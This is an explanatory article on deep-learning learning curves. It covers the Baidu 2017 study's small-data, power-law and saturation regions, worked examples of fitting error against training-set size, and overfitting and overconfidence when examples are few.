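# The three regions of deep-learning learning curves: small-data overfitting, power-law improvement and saturation

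## Learning curves over training-set size and their three regions

A machine-learning model derives a rule from examples instead of following one written by a programmer. To build a photo classifier, engineers collect photographs that people have labelled "cat", "dog" or "lorry", and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels. A learning curve plots the model's error on examples it did not train on against the number of examples it did train on, which shows how much the model gains from more data. People who pay for data use the curve for planning. For example, a team with 10,000 labelled photographs may want to know how much the error would fall with 100,000.

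In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu's research laboratory divided the learning curves of deep neural networks into three regions. In the small-data region, the network has too few examples to do much better than guess. In the power-law region, each doubling of the data cuts error by the same fraction. In the third, which they named the "irreducible error region", the curve flattens toward a floor. "Saturation region" is a broader term, because a curve can also flatten when the model is too small.

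### What counts as error

Training error is a model's error on the examples it was trained on, and test error is its error on new examples from the same source. A learning curve plots test error. Nobody can compute a model's error over every possible photograph, so practitioners hold back a random part of the data and use the error on it as an estimate, as the chapter *Generalization* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* explains. Two random training sets of 100 photographs can also produce quite different models, so Viering and Loog's (2021) review, *The Shape of Learning Curves*, defines the curve as an average over many random training sets of each size.

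The simplest measure of error is the share of wrong answers. The other common measure is cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 on that example. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. According to lecture notes from the University of Cambridge, gradient descent, the usual training method, needs a quantity that changes smoothly as the parameters change, and the share of wrong answers is not differentiable. Training therefore minimises cross-entropy, even when the final evaluation counts mistakes.

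Both measures have a guess level, which is the error of a model that has learned nothing from its inputs. With ten equally common classes, a random guess is wrong 90% of the time, and a model that spreads its probability evenly has a cross-entropy of about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10). With 1,000 classes, the figures are 99.9% and 6.9. If one class is much more common than the rest, the guess level is lower, because always predicting that class beats random guessing. When the target is a number, guessing means predicting the average every time. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, found that Lasso, a linear method that shrinks its coefficients toward zero, did this on small training sets. It shrank them all to zero and predicted the average for every row, so its error did not change as rows were added.

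A model overfits when it fits the training examples, including their accidents and mislabelled items, in ways that do not carry over to new ones. Its training error is then usually well below its test error. A network flexible enough to reproduce any labels can reach zero training error by memorising, and its training error then gives no information about its test error, which may be very high or quite low. A test error at the guess level does not show whether the model overfitted, because it may have memorised every training photograph or failed to fit even those.

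A model's capacity is how much it can memorise. Parameter count is only a rough guide to this, so Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, measured it directly. They trained a network on a small set, checked that it classified every training example correctly, then retrained it from scratch on a larger random set, and repeated this until the network failed. After a failure they tried three more times, in case the first was a fluke. They took the largest set the network fitted perfectly as its capacity, which depended on the type of network, the training method and the data. Networks often fitted far fewer examples than they had parameters, and they fitted fewer examples with random labels than with correct ones. The training-set size at which a perfect fit is only just possible is called the interpolation threshold, and it is important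 for learning curves that do not follow the usual pattern.

### Three plots that share a name

"Learning curve" also names two other plots, and many confident statements about the shape of "the" learning curve turn out to concern different ones. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, separate them by what is on the horizontal axis:

| Horizontal axis | What stays fixed | Name in Mohr and van Rijn | Common alternative |
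| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of training examples | The learning method | Observation learning curve | Learning curve |
| Training time, or passes over the data | The training set | Iteration learning curve | Training curve |
| Model size | The training set | Capacity curve | Complexity curve |

Training curves and learning curves look alike because both usually fall steeply and then level off. A training curve follows a model as it revisits the same examples, and flattens when the model has extracted what it can from them, whereas each point on a learning curve adds new examples. If every training run continues until progress stops, the end of each training curve supplies one point on the learning curve. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, argues that calling a learning curve "exponential" or "power-law" has no meaning until the author specifies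 the horizontal axis.

The term "learning curve" is confusing partly because of its history. Viering and Loog trace the idea to Ebbinghaus, who reported in 1885 how many repetitions a person needed to memorise increasingly long strings of meaningless syllables, which is closer to a training curve. In a 1958 paper on the perceptron, an early neural network, Rosenblatt also used the term for plots of progress during training. Foley was possibly the first to run an experiment that plotted performance on new data against the number of training examples, while theoretical work on such curves goes back at least to 1965.

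### The general formula

The formula that researchers fit most often to learning curves has three constants:

error(n) = a·n^(−b) + c

Here n is the number of training examples, and c is the floor that error approaches as n grows without limit. The first term, a·n^(−b), is the part of the error that more data can remove. The constant a sets its scale, and b sets how fast it shrinks. Doubling n multiplies the term by 2^(−b) for any starting n. The exponent of the power law is −b, although some papers report it as b.

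Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(error − c) = log a − b·log n

This is the equation of a straight line in log n with slope −b, so the first term is straight on log-log axes, where each step along either axis multiplies the value by a constant. The curve of total error is straight only if c is zero. Its slope at any point is −b multiplied by (error − c)/error, the share of the error that more data can still remove. That share is close to 1 while error is far above the floor c and shrinks toward 0 as error nears it, so the curve flattens.

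Mohr and van Rijn write that two groups of researchers apparently arrived at this three-constant form independently, and that it has since become by far the most prominent choice. Viering and Loog consider the floor necessary for any hard real-world task, but they consider the power law only a good candidate, since exponential and other forms sometimes fit as well or better.

### A ten-class example

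Suppose a network sorts photographs into ten equally common classes and its share of mistakes follows

error(n) = 0.05 + 4·n^(−0.4)

capped at the guess level of 0.90. The numbers are invented. The cap is necessary because at ten examples the formula alone gives 1.64, and nobody can be wrong 164% of the time.

| Training examples | Error | Slope on log-log axes | Region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
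| 10 | 0.90 | 0 | Small-data |
| 100 | 0.68 | −0.37 | Power-law |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | −0.33 | Power-law |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | −0.27 | Power-law, starting to bend |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | −0.18 | Saturation setting in |
| 1,000,000 | 0.066 | −0.10 | Saturation |
| 10,000,000 | 0.056 | −0.05 | Saturation |

Up to about 48 examples, the cap keeps the error at the guess level, so this network would do no better with 40 photographs than with 10. A real curve leaves the guess level more gradually than one with an artificial cap. Beyond about 48 examples, each doubling of the data reduces the first term by 24%. Going from 100 to 1,000 photographs more than halves the error.

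At about 57,000 examples, the first term has shrunk to 0.05, the same size as the floor. The slope there is exactly half its full value, so it is a convenient place to put the boundary with the saturation region. Past it, additional data help less and less. Increasing the training set from one million to ten million photographs lowers the error by one percentage point.

Other boundaries are equally defensible. Mohr and van Rijn define the saturation point as the size after which error stays within a small tolerance of its limit. The invented curve saturates at 3.2 million examples with a tolerance of 0.01 and at about a billion with 0.001, so a claim that a curve "has saturated" needs to state the tolerance. They also define an earlier marker, the size from which multiplying the data by a fixed factor yields less than a chosen improvement. With a factor of two and an improvement of one percentage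 point, the invented curve reaches this marker at about 92,000 examples.

Leaving out the floor can make forecasts too optimistic. An analyst who drew a straight line on log-log axes through only the errors at 100 and 10,000 examples would estimate an exponent of −0.33 instead of −0.4. Extended to ten million examples, that line predicts an error below 0.02. The true error is 0.056, nearly four times as high, and the analyst could not have detected the problem from the two measurements alone.

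### One model throughout, or the best model at each size

A learning curve can come from two different experiments. For a fixed-model curve, the researcher keeps one model size and changes only the amount of data. For a best-fit curve, the researcher tries several sizes at each amount of data and plots the best result. Mohr and van Rijn call this a possibility curve when the candidates include entirely different methods.

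Fixed-model and best-fit curves differ mainly in the error level at which they flatten. Novikov divides error into the standard three parts. Bayes error remains even for the best possible predictor, because the inputs do not fully determine the answers. Approximation error is the extra error from using a class of models too limited to express the best rule. Estimation error comes from having only finitely many examples, and it is the only part that more data reduce. A fixed-model curve therefore flattens at the Bayes error plus that model's approximation error, while a best-fit curve can keep falling as larger models replace smaller ones.

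A second, larger network trained on the same ten classes might have error 0.02 + 6·n^(−0.4). At 1,000 photographs its error is higher than the smaller network's, 0.40 against 0.30. The two curves cross at about 36,000 photographs, and at a million the larger network has the lower error, 0.044 against 0.066. The best-fit curve follows the smaller network up to the crossing and the larger one after it. Crossings like this are common in practice. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of decision trees with logistic regression, a simpler method, in which the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets.

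Recent work on tabular data, the rows and columns of a spreadsheet, includes an example of each design. Ding fitted the three-constant formula to 1,648 curves and held every model's settings fixed at all data sizes to isolate the effect of data. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) repeatedly doubled the training set from 10,000 rows to more than five million and retuned most of their methods at each step, with 100 trials apiece. In a separate sweep over network sizes, tuning favoured larger networks as the rows increased, so long as the test rows came from the same distribution as the training rows. When the test rows came from a different distribution, such as a later period, networks beyond a moderate size brought little or no consistent benefit, so a best-fit curve depends on the held-out data used to judge which model is best.

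Fixing the settings also has a drawback. Viering and Loog point out that the ideal settings can depend strongly on the amount of data, so a researcher who tunes once and reuses the result will draw a curve that is too high at some training-set sizes. Retuning at each size avoids this, but it requires many more training runs and changes what the exponent measures. The falling part of a fixed-model curve is the estimation error of one model, while on a best-fit curve the model also grows, so approximation error falls too. Exponents from the two kinds of curve are therefore not directly comparable. Hestness and colleagues drew both kinds for machine translation, and the best-fit curve had the longer power-law region and the shallower slope.

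## The 2017 Baidu study that named the regions

Before 2017, most theoretical work predicted that error falls as a power law with an exponent of −0.5 or −1, meaning that halving the error takes four times the data in the first case and twice the data in the second. Measurements on real tasks were scarce, and each covered a single application. In 2001 Banko and Brill trained programs to choose between easily confused words, using subsets of a billion words of text. Deep Speech 2 (2016) reported what looked like a power law when a fixed speech-recognition network was trained on more and more audio. In 2017 Sun and colleagues at Google concluded that image-classification accuracy rises with the logarithm of the data, which is not a power law.

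Hestness and colleagues wanted a single procedure that would work across applications. They ran it on six neural-network models in machine translation, language modelling (predicting the next word or character in a text), image classification and speech recognition. The experiments took about 50 years of computing time on graphics processors.

### Method

For each application, the team chose a network that had recently achieved the best published result on a large dataset, and first reproduced that result. They then shuffled the dataset and took random subsets, each about twice as large as the last (0.1% of the data, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on), spanning two to three orders of magnitude. They evaluated every network on the same validation set, which shared no examples with any subset, so the errors along a curve were directly comparable.

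Next they removed regularisation, the techniques that keep a network from fitting its training examples too closely. The main one was weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values. They could then look for the smallest network able to overfit each subset, which indicated how large a network that amount of data needed. The translation networks still used dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step, although runs without it gave similar exponents. The image networks still used data augmentation, meaning random flips and changes of brightness and colour.

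On the smallest subset, the team tried many combinations of depth and width and kept the network with the lowest validation loss. For each larger subset, they scaled that network up, in proportion to the data or more slowly, and tested randomly chosen networks near the projected size. In most cases they also varied the batch size (the number of examples processed before each update) and the learning rate (how large each update is), and sometimes repeated runs with new random seeds. The best networks at each subset size make up a best-fit curve.

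Choosing the best network and reporting its error on the same validation set makes each point slightly too low, because the choice tends to favor networks that did well on that set by chance. The team required a large validation set, which keeps this bias small. For translation, they avoided the bias by choosing networks on one year's set of news sentences and measuring error on sets from other years.

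### The exponents

All the exponents below come from best-fit curves. The last two columns are arithmetic on the exponent.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Cut in error from doubling the data | Data needed to halve error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German–English translation | Share of wrong tokens | −0.128 | 8.5% | 225× |
| Predicting words | Cross-entropy | −0.066 | 4.4% | 39,000× |
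| Predicting characters | Cross-entropy | −0.094 | 6.3% | 1,600× |
| ImageNet photographs | Top-1 error | −0.309 | 19% | 9.4× |
| ImageNet photographs | Top-5 error | −0.488 | 29% | 4.1× |
| ImageNet photographs | Cross-entropy | −0.350 | 22% | 7.2× |
| Speech recognition | Share of wrong characters | −0.299 | 19% | 10× |

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a translation program splits its text into. ImageNet is a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Top-1 error is the share of photographs a network classifies wrongly, while top-5 error counts a mistake only if the right class is not among the network's five best guesses.

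Multiplying the data by k multiplies the error by k^β, where β is the exponent. Doubling the data therefore multiplies top-1 error by 2^(−0.309), or 0.81, a cut of 19%. Halving the error takes 1/|β| doublings, which is 3.24 for top-1 error, or about 9 times the data, and 15.2 for the word models. Because β is in the denominator, rounding it matters more when it is close to zero. The unrounded word exponent, −0.0656, gives 39,000 times the data, and the rounded −0.066 gives 36,000.

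The figure of 39,000 illustrates how shallow the slope was and is not a target for data collection. Text is partly unpredictable, so some loss would remain however much text a model was trained on, and it may be impossible to halve the present loss.

In their introduction, Hestness and colleagues gave the range of exponents as −0.07 to −0.35. The exponent for top-5 error, −0.488, lies well outside that range, and the summary table in their appendix omits it. This may be because they thought curves were more predictable when the measure was a true distance between prediction and answer, and the appendix points out that top-5 error is not. The same image experiments produced three exponents under three measures, so an exponent depends on how a task is scored as well as on the task itself. The table's rows therefore cannot simply rank tasks by difficulty, since the −0.066 for words is based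 on cross-entropy and the −0.309 for photographs on the share of mistakes.

Even so, every exponent was shallower than the −0.5 of classical theory. The team could not explain this, although their appendix derives −0.5 for the simple case of estimating a coin's bias by counting flips.

### Evidence for each region

The small-data region appeared in the image experiments. Hestness and colleagues trained ResNets, deep image networks whose layers have bypass connections, on one to 800 photographs per class. Below about 25 per class, top-1 error was close to the 99.9% expected from guessing, and cross-entropy was above its guessing level of 6.9, which can happen when a model is confidently wrong. The models ranged from 89,000 to 121 million parameters, so excess size alone is an unlikely explanation.

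The figure of 25 comes from ResNets trained without weight decay on one dataset. The team reported no similar plateau for text, translation or speech, where even the smallest subsets were apparently large enough to learn from. They also warned that networks with badly chosen training settings or starting values sometimes stayed at the guess level despite having enough data for the power-law region. A flat left end of the curve can therefore reflect a faulty training run, which calls for better settings.

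The evidence for the power-law region was much broader, because all four applications showed one. The straight stretch varied in length. On ImageNet, it ran from about 25 to 800 photographs per class, a 32-fold range. The word models covered a 400-fold range, from 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word collection, and the character models covered a similar one, from 0.01% to 4%.

The learning curves flattened when the team held the network's size fixed. In speech recognition, with 11,940 hours of labelled audio available, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. A network with 87 million stayed close to the best-fit curve up to larger amounts of data. All three used the same audio, so the plateaus came from the networks' limited capacity. The team also saw flattening in translation, where they fitted the three-constant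 formula with its floor to networks of 17 million and 48 million parameters. The fitted curves differed from the measured errors by less than 0.6%. Their exponents, −0.360 and −0.300, describe the approach to a floor, so they are not comparable with the best-fit curve's −0.128.

The team had almost no evidence from real tasks for the region they named "irreducible error", which covered Bayes error and other lasting causes, such as wrong labels. They wrote that they had "yet to reach the irreducible error region for real applications", and had confirmed such a limit only on toy problems. Their well-known sketch of the three regions, which they called a cartoon, therefore combines two measured regions with a conjectured one. The conjecture is reasonable, since some photographs are mislabelled and some speech is ambiguous. But the experiments could not show where the error floor lies on any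 of the four tasks, or whether the curve bends toward it gently or sharply.

Later work adopted the whole sketch anyway. *Scaling laws literature review* (Villalobos, 2023), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, opens with it as the common shape of a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its data, size or computing budget. Villalobos also wrote that the modern study of such laws arguably began with the Baidu paper. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) still draws a plateau at the level of guessing, a straight decline and a floor.

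### Better networks shifted the curve without steepening it

The result with the most practical consequences was that changing a network's design barely changed how fast its error fell with more data. For word prediction, the team compared two recurrent networks, which read a text one item at a time and carry a memory forward. The LSTM, then the standard, had an exponent of −0.066, and the newer recurrent highway network had one of −0.070. Deepening the LSTM from two layers to four made it about 1.5% less accurate but left the relative gain from extra data unchanged. In speech recognition, Deep Speech 2 and a network built on a different principle had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296.

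Changing the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter updates, had a similar effect. For character prediction, plain stochastic gradient descent gave a slope of −0.0936, and the more elaborate Adam gave −0.0954 with a loss about 5% lower throughout. At that slope, lowering the loss by 5% would otherwise take about 1.7 times as much data. However, Adam's best networks needed roughly 8 to 11 times as many parameters.

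Hestness and colleagues concluded that if competing designs have parallel learning curves, the one that performs best on a small dataset will also perform best on a large one. They suggested that researchers search for new designs on small subsets, where training takes less compute, and then scale up the best one. The subset has to lie within the power-law region, and the team left open how to check that in advance.

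The general claim in their abstract, that model improvements do not appear to affect the exponent, is based on only a few comparisons among recurrent networks for text and speech. The image experiments used only ResNets, and the translation experiments used a single design. Later work on tabular data supports the finding. Rubachev and colleagues could fit their methods with one shared exponent per dataset on seven of eight datasets, with little loss of accuracy.

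A later theoretical result suggests that the choice of optimizer can change the slope. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) simulated a simplified network that trains only its last layer. With data whose statistics resemble those of natural language, plain gradient descent gave an exponent of about −0.12, while a method that rescales each update to the structure of the data gave −0.31. They measured the exponent against model size, with the training set growing alongside, and had not yet tested whether the effect carries over to full-scale language models. The result therefore does not contradict the Baidu measurements, but it makes it risky to assume that no optimizer can change a slope.

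### The 2019 projections

Three members of the team, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, later used the fitted power laws for forecasting in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019). They collected target error rates from deep-learning experts and from published estimates of the lowest possible error, then used each power law to calculate how much data would be needed to reach the target.

The 2017 experiments also produced a second set of power laws, for the size of the best network at each amount of data. That size grew more slowly than the data. For photographs the exponent was 0.573, so doubling the number of images required about 49% more parameters. With both sets of laws, the researchers could project data, network size and training time together.

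| Task | Best error at the time | Target | More data | More parameters | One pass over the data on one chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting words | 3.37 nats per word | 2.48 | 100× | 23× | 84 years |
| Predicting characters | 1.30 bits per character | 0.70 | 971× | 456× | 9,600 years |
| Translation | 28% of tokens | 12% | 750× | 90× | 44 years |
| Speech recognition | 9.5% of characters | 4% | 33× | 6.6× | 93 days |
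| ImageNet photographs | 19.4% top-1 | 5% | 81× | 12× | 84 days |

Cross-entropy is measured in nats when computed with the natural logarithm and in bits when computed with the base-2 logarithm. The chip is hypothetical, similar to the best graphics processors of the day but with unlimited memory.

The top three rows differ from the bottom two mostly because of their exponents. Speech recognition needed its error cut by more than half and the word models by only a quarter, yet the word models required three times the increase in data. On this basis, the researchers urged hardware designers to give recurrent networks more memory.

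When the slope is shallow, a small change in the exponent also changes the forecast a lot. For characters, the printed exponent of −0.092 implies about 840 times the data, while −0.090 implies about 970 times, which is the published figure, so rounding may account for the whole gap. Rounding cannot explain the gap for speech, where the printed exponent of −0.291 implies about 20 times the data and the published figure is 33.

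A larger weakness is that the projections extend a straight line down to the target. The word and character targets sit near Claude Shannon's 1951 estimates of how unpredictable English is, where one would expect the curve to have flattened. If 2.48 nats were the floor for words, only 0.89 nats of a 3.37 loss, about 26%, would be removable, and a measured slope of −0.066 would mean that the removable part shrinks with an exponent of about −0.25. A hundred times more data would lower the loss to 2.76, still above the 2.48 target, which no finite amount of data would reach.

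The floor is probably lower than Shannon's estimates, at least for characters. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports a loss of 0.64 bits per byte for Kimi-K2-Base, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, and extrapolates to a floor of 0.59. A byte is about one character in plain English. The test text differs from the 2019 one, so the comparison is loose, but Kimi-K2-Base appears to have passed the 0.70 target. It is not a recurrent network, so the forecast for recurrent networks remains untested.

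### Limits of the 2017 measurements

None of the six models was a transformer, a design that had appeared only months before the paper and that nearly all large language models have used since. The text, translation and speech networks were all recurrent, so the exponent of −0.066 was measured on recurrent networks trained on up to 400 million words and is not a direct estimate for a current language model. Computing limits also affected the right-hand ends of the curves. The team hit these limits on the largest datasets in every application, most often when a large network no longer fitted in a processor's memory.

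Apart from the two fixed-size translation curves, the team fitted straight lines without a floor. This matters most for text, where the fitted exponent of −0.0656 lowers the loss by only about a third over the 400-fold range of the word experiments. A curve with a floor at half the final loss, drawn through the same two end points, would depart from the straight line by only about 1.4% in the middle, but its exponent would be −0.11, which is 70% steeper. A close straight-line fit can therefore leave the true exponent quite uncertain.

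Other researchers have measured the effect directly. *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022), which adopts the Baidu names for the regions, notes that exponents are smaller when the floor is not subtracted from the error. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits loss against model size for six Pythia language models and finds that leaving out the floor changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two. Viering and Loog cite an earlier study of error rates that included a floor and found exponents of −0.3 and −0.7, steeper than most of Baidu's.

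They also criticise how the Baidu team arrived at its straight lines. The team did not compare the power law with other formulas or test how well it fitted, and the line emerged only after heavy tuning at every data size. Error often rose above the line on larger subsets, starting at 10% of the billion-word collection for the word models and 2% for the character models. The team took this as a sign of poor settings and searched more extensively for better ones. Larger batches and learning rates closed much of the gap.

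Their reading has some merit. Tuning cannot push a network below the lowest error that the data allow, so wherever it helped, the drift was at least partly a training problem. But the procedure was one-sided, because the team searched again when points fell above the line but not when they fell on it. A curve that had started to level off toward an error floor would also have put its last points above the line, and the tuned word models ended up "at or just above" it. The team expected further searching to close the remaining gap but did not do that search.

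## Overfitting when there are too few examples

The left end of the Baidu sketch is flat because the networks there do no better than guessing. But a network trained on too little data usually classifies every training example correctly and still gets a third, or even three quarters, of new examples wrong.

### How a network fits a small training set

Suppose a training set holds five photographs of cats and five of dogs, and the network can detect 1,000 features unrelated to the animal, such as a bright corner or a red object in the background. Suppose each feature is present or absent in each photograph at random, like the toss of a coin. The chance that a given feature appears in all five cat photographs and in none of the dog photographs is 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024. The reverse pattern is equally likely. Among 1,000 features, about two will therefore separate the classes perfectly by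 accident. A network that relied on one of them would have zero training error but be wrong on half of all new photographs. With 20 training photographs, the expected number of such features drops to 0.002.

A real network can also combine features and bend its answers around individual photographs, so far more than two accidental rules fit the data. All of these rules have zero training error, so the training procedure determines which one the network learns. The procedure starts from random parameters and changes them in small steps. Researchers call its tendency to end at some rules more often than others its implicit bias. According to *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025), this bias depends on the training settings. Larger learning rates and smaller batches produced networks that divided the input space into fewer decision regions, and networks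 with fewer regions did better on new examples. One plausible reason is that fewer regions leave less room for exceptions around single odd or mislabelled examples.

A trained network has usually learned a mixture of the real pattern and accidents of its training examples. *Inferring the Number of Quantum State Transfers with Neural Networks* (2026) isolates the accidental part in a physics problem by giving some networks an angle that has no bearing on the answer. With scarce data, adding this input raised accuracy on the training set from 87% to 90% but lowered accuracy on held-out data from 83% to 74%.

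Networks trained on different samples should disagree, because each sample contains different chance patterns. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Variance*, trained five copies of an image network on random halves of a dataset in which they had shuffled 20% of the labels, and compared each copy's answers with the majority vote of all five. During training, disagreement followed the test error almost exactly, even in its small fluctuations, while the error of the majority vote fell early and stayed low. Each half still contained tens of thousands of images, so the experiment supports this mechanism but doesn't measure the effect of having too few examples.

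### Overfitting and guessing

Test error no better than guessing does not by itself mean that a network has overfitted. An overfitted network can also do far better than guessing. In *Large Neural Networks Learning from Scratch with Very Few Data*, Linse and Martinetz (2022) trained a network on about 30 photographs of each of 200 bird species. It made no mistakes on the training photographs and classified 30% of new ones correctly. The network had overfitted severely, but its accuracy on new photographs was still 60 times that of guessing.

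The term "small-data region" has come to cover both models that do no better than guessing and models whose test error is well above their training error, because both conditions occur at the left end of the curve and ease as data are added. Hestness and colleagues used the term for guessing, while other researchers look for the point where training and test error meet. *Self-Shielded Multigroup Microscopic Cross Section Generation Using Targeted Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) plots both losses against the number of samples for a network that approximates nuclear-reactor data, and finds that they converge above about 2,500 samples. At the full 10,000 samples, the training loss was 0.00313 and the test loss 0.00323.

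Defining the small-data region by the gap between training and test error works poorly for large classifiers. If a network reaches zero training error at every training-set size, the gap equals the test error and closes only as the test error falls to zero. Most of the power-law region would then count as small-data. The guess level is a usable boundary for the small-data region, although overfitting can continue at much larger training-set sizes.

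Reports from applied fields sometimes do not distinguish overfitting from failure to converge. *Machine Learning Models to Identify Promising Nested Antiresonance Nodeless Fiber Designs* (2026) states that with 1,500 or fewer optical-fibre designs, the network "overfitted the data or did not converge". Training error distinguishes the two. Overfitting requires more data or stronger regularization, while failure to converge requires better training settings.

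The three-constant formula also fits worst at this end of the curve. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, fitted it to 16 image classifiers, leaving out one training-set size at a time and predicting the error there. The predictions were off by about 2.4 percentage points at 25 images per class, and by 0.5 to 0.9 points at 50 to 400 images per class.

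### A loss worse than guessing

With few examples, a network's cross-entropy loss can be far above the guess level even though it makes fewer mistakes than guessing would. Suppose a network sorts inputs into 1,000 equally common classes, is right 10% of the time, and always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.999. It spreads the remaining 0.001 evenly over the other 999 classes, so each has a probability of about one in a million. The loss is 0.001 when the network is right and 13.8 when it is wrong, so the average is 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 13.8, or about 12.4. Giving every class the same probability would result in a loss of about 6.9.

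| Predictions | Share of mistakes | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal probability for every class | 99.9% | 6.91 |
| Right 10% of the time, probability 0.999 | 90% | 12.43 |
| Same answers, probability 0.5 | 90% | 6.91 |
| Same answers, probability 0.1 | 90% | 6.54 |

The network gives the same answers in each of the last three rows. Its loss is lowest when its confidence is 0.1, which equals its accuracy, and is worse than guessing once its confidence passes about 0.5.

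Training normally produces this overconfidence. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, training reduces the loss mainly by pushing the probabilities of those answers closer to 1. This also raises the network's confidence on new examples, including the ones it gets wrong. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates this with 12 noisy training images of plus signs and circles and a validation set of 150. The training loss fell steadily to zero, while the validation loss fell and then rose.

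A simple way to correct this overconfidence is to divide the network's raw scores by one number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even without changing which class ranks first. In the invented example, a temperature of about 2.9 lowers the confidence from 0.999 to 0.1 and the loss from 12.4 to 6.5, but the error rate stays at 90%.

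### *Small Data, Big Decisions*

Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020), in *Small Data, Big Decisions*, used this correction to measure learning curves down to a few examples per class. They trained many network designs on subsets of four image collections, the largest being ImageNet. They used 90% of each subset for training and 10% to choose the learning rate and the temperature, then measured error on separate images. They did not stop any run early.

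On small subsets of ImageNet, a 101-layer ResNet memorised its training photographs within a few thousand updates. Its loss on held-out photographs then rose steeply, as expected from overfitting, but its error rate on them levelled off without getting noticeably worse. When the researchers adjusted the softmax temperature, which controls how confident the predictions are, the loss levelled off too. They concluded that further training mostly made the network overconfident, without harmfully shifting the boundaries between classes.

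Larger networks did no worse on small subsets. With about 2.3 photographs per class, a ResNet with 16 times the usual number of parameters did at least as well as the standard one. That comparison is a weak test, because on very small sets every network starts near a uniform guess, which leaves little room for one to beat another. Stronger evidence is that the size needed for near-best performance hardly depended on the amount of data. The ResNet needed about 384 channels (parallel feature detectors) in its first block, whether it trained on 10,000 photographs or 1.2 million.

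The Baidu measurements conflict with this. Their best image networks grew at a rate that implies about 15 times as many parameters for the same 120-fold increase in data. The difference may come from how each team scored its networks. Hestness and colleagues selected them by validation loss and described no correction for overconfidence, so a large network trained on a small subset could score worse than a smaller one even if its answers were as good. However, they too found that very small networks did badly, since even the smallest subsets required at least 3.4 million parameters.

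Bornschein and colleagues also found no two sufficiently large designs whose learning curves crossed by more than the measurement noise. The gaps between designs were widest at intermediate dataset sizes, because all the curves start near the level of random guessing and presumably approach the same limit. On ImageNet, 128,000 photographs were enough to rank the designs reliably, and training took four to seven times fewer updates than on the full set. Bornschein and colleagues call it a hypothesis that the ranking stays the same across dataset sizes, and they know of no theoretical argument for it.

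### Networks with 140 million parameters and a few thousand photographs

Linse and Martinetz trained each network without the aid of pretraining, augmentation, weight decay or dropout. Training lasted 300 passes over the data, by which time the network always had zero training error. They ran each experiment five times with different random starting values, and the table gives the average percentage of new photographs classified correctly. The last column lists results from earlier publications for support vector machines, an older method that relies on hand-designed image features.

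| Photographs (training examples per class) | Guess | ResNet-18, 11 million parameters | ResNet-101, 43 million | VGG19, 140 million | Older method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 bird species (30) | 0.5 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 aircraft models (67) | 1.0 | 49.9 | 58.9 | 68.8 | 48.7 |
| 102 kinds of flower (10) | 1.0 | 37.2 | 40.5 | 37.0 | 43.0 |
| 196 car models (about 42) | 0.5 | 20.3 | 24.3 | 16.1 | 69.5 |

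VGG19 learned from the bird photographs even though it had about 23,000 parameters for each one. After training on 20 photographs each of aeroplanes and motorbikes, it told the two apart about 95% of the time. Some rules fit the training set and fail completely on new photographs, but none of the runs ended at one, and the five repetitions of an experiment usually differed by only one or two percentage points.

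These results show that perfect memorisation and useful learning can coexist, but not that memorisation was harmless, since every network memorised and none was stopped earlier for comparison. ResNet-101 beat ResNet-18 in every row, but VGG19 did worse than ResNet-18 on flowers and cars, so the results only partly support Linse and Martinetz's conclusion that the two larger networks were consistently better than the smallest. VGG19 also differs from the ResNets in design, with most of its parameters in its final layers, so comparing it with them cannot isolate the effect of size.

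### Big models and big data

Textbooks often warn that big models need big data. The car photographs support this warning if it means that a large network starting from random parameters needs many examples to be useful. The best network there reached 24%, against 69.5% for the older method. But the image experiments mostly contradict the warning if it means that a smaller network would do better on a small dataset. Hoiem and colleagues were surprised to find that larger networks helped "especially for small training sets", although most of their networks started from parameters already trained on ImageNet.

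A larger language model can do worse than a smaller one on limited text because its weight decay is too low. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) trained models of different sizes repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens of web text. With weight decay at 0.1, the customary value carried over from training on much more text, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher validation loss than one with 600 million, even though the team tuned the learning rate and number of passes for each. After the team also tuned weight decay, the best value rose with model size, from 0.8 at 150 million parameters to 3.2 at 600 million and above, and the loss fell steadily as the models grew. These losses had no temperature correction, so overconfidence may explain part of the larger model's original disadvantage.

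### Plateaus caused by poor settings

Poor settings or starting values can also keep a network from doing better than guessing, a failure that Hestness and colleagues called an "accuracy cliff". If the random starting parameters are too small or too large, the signal fades or explodes as it passes through the layers, and the updates carry little information.

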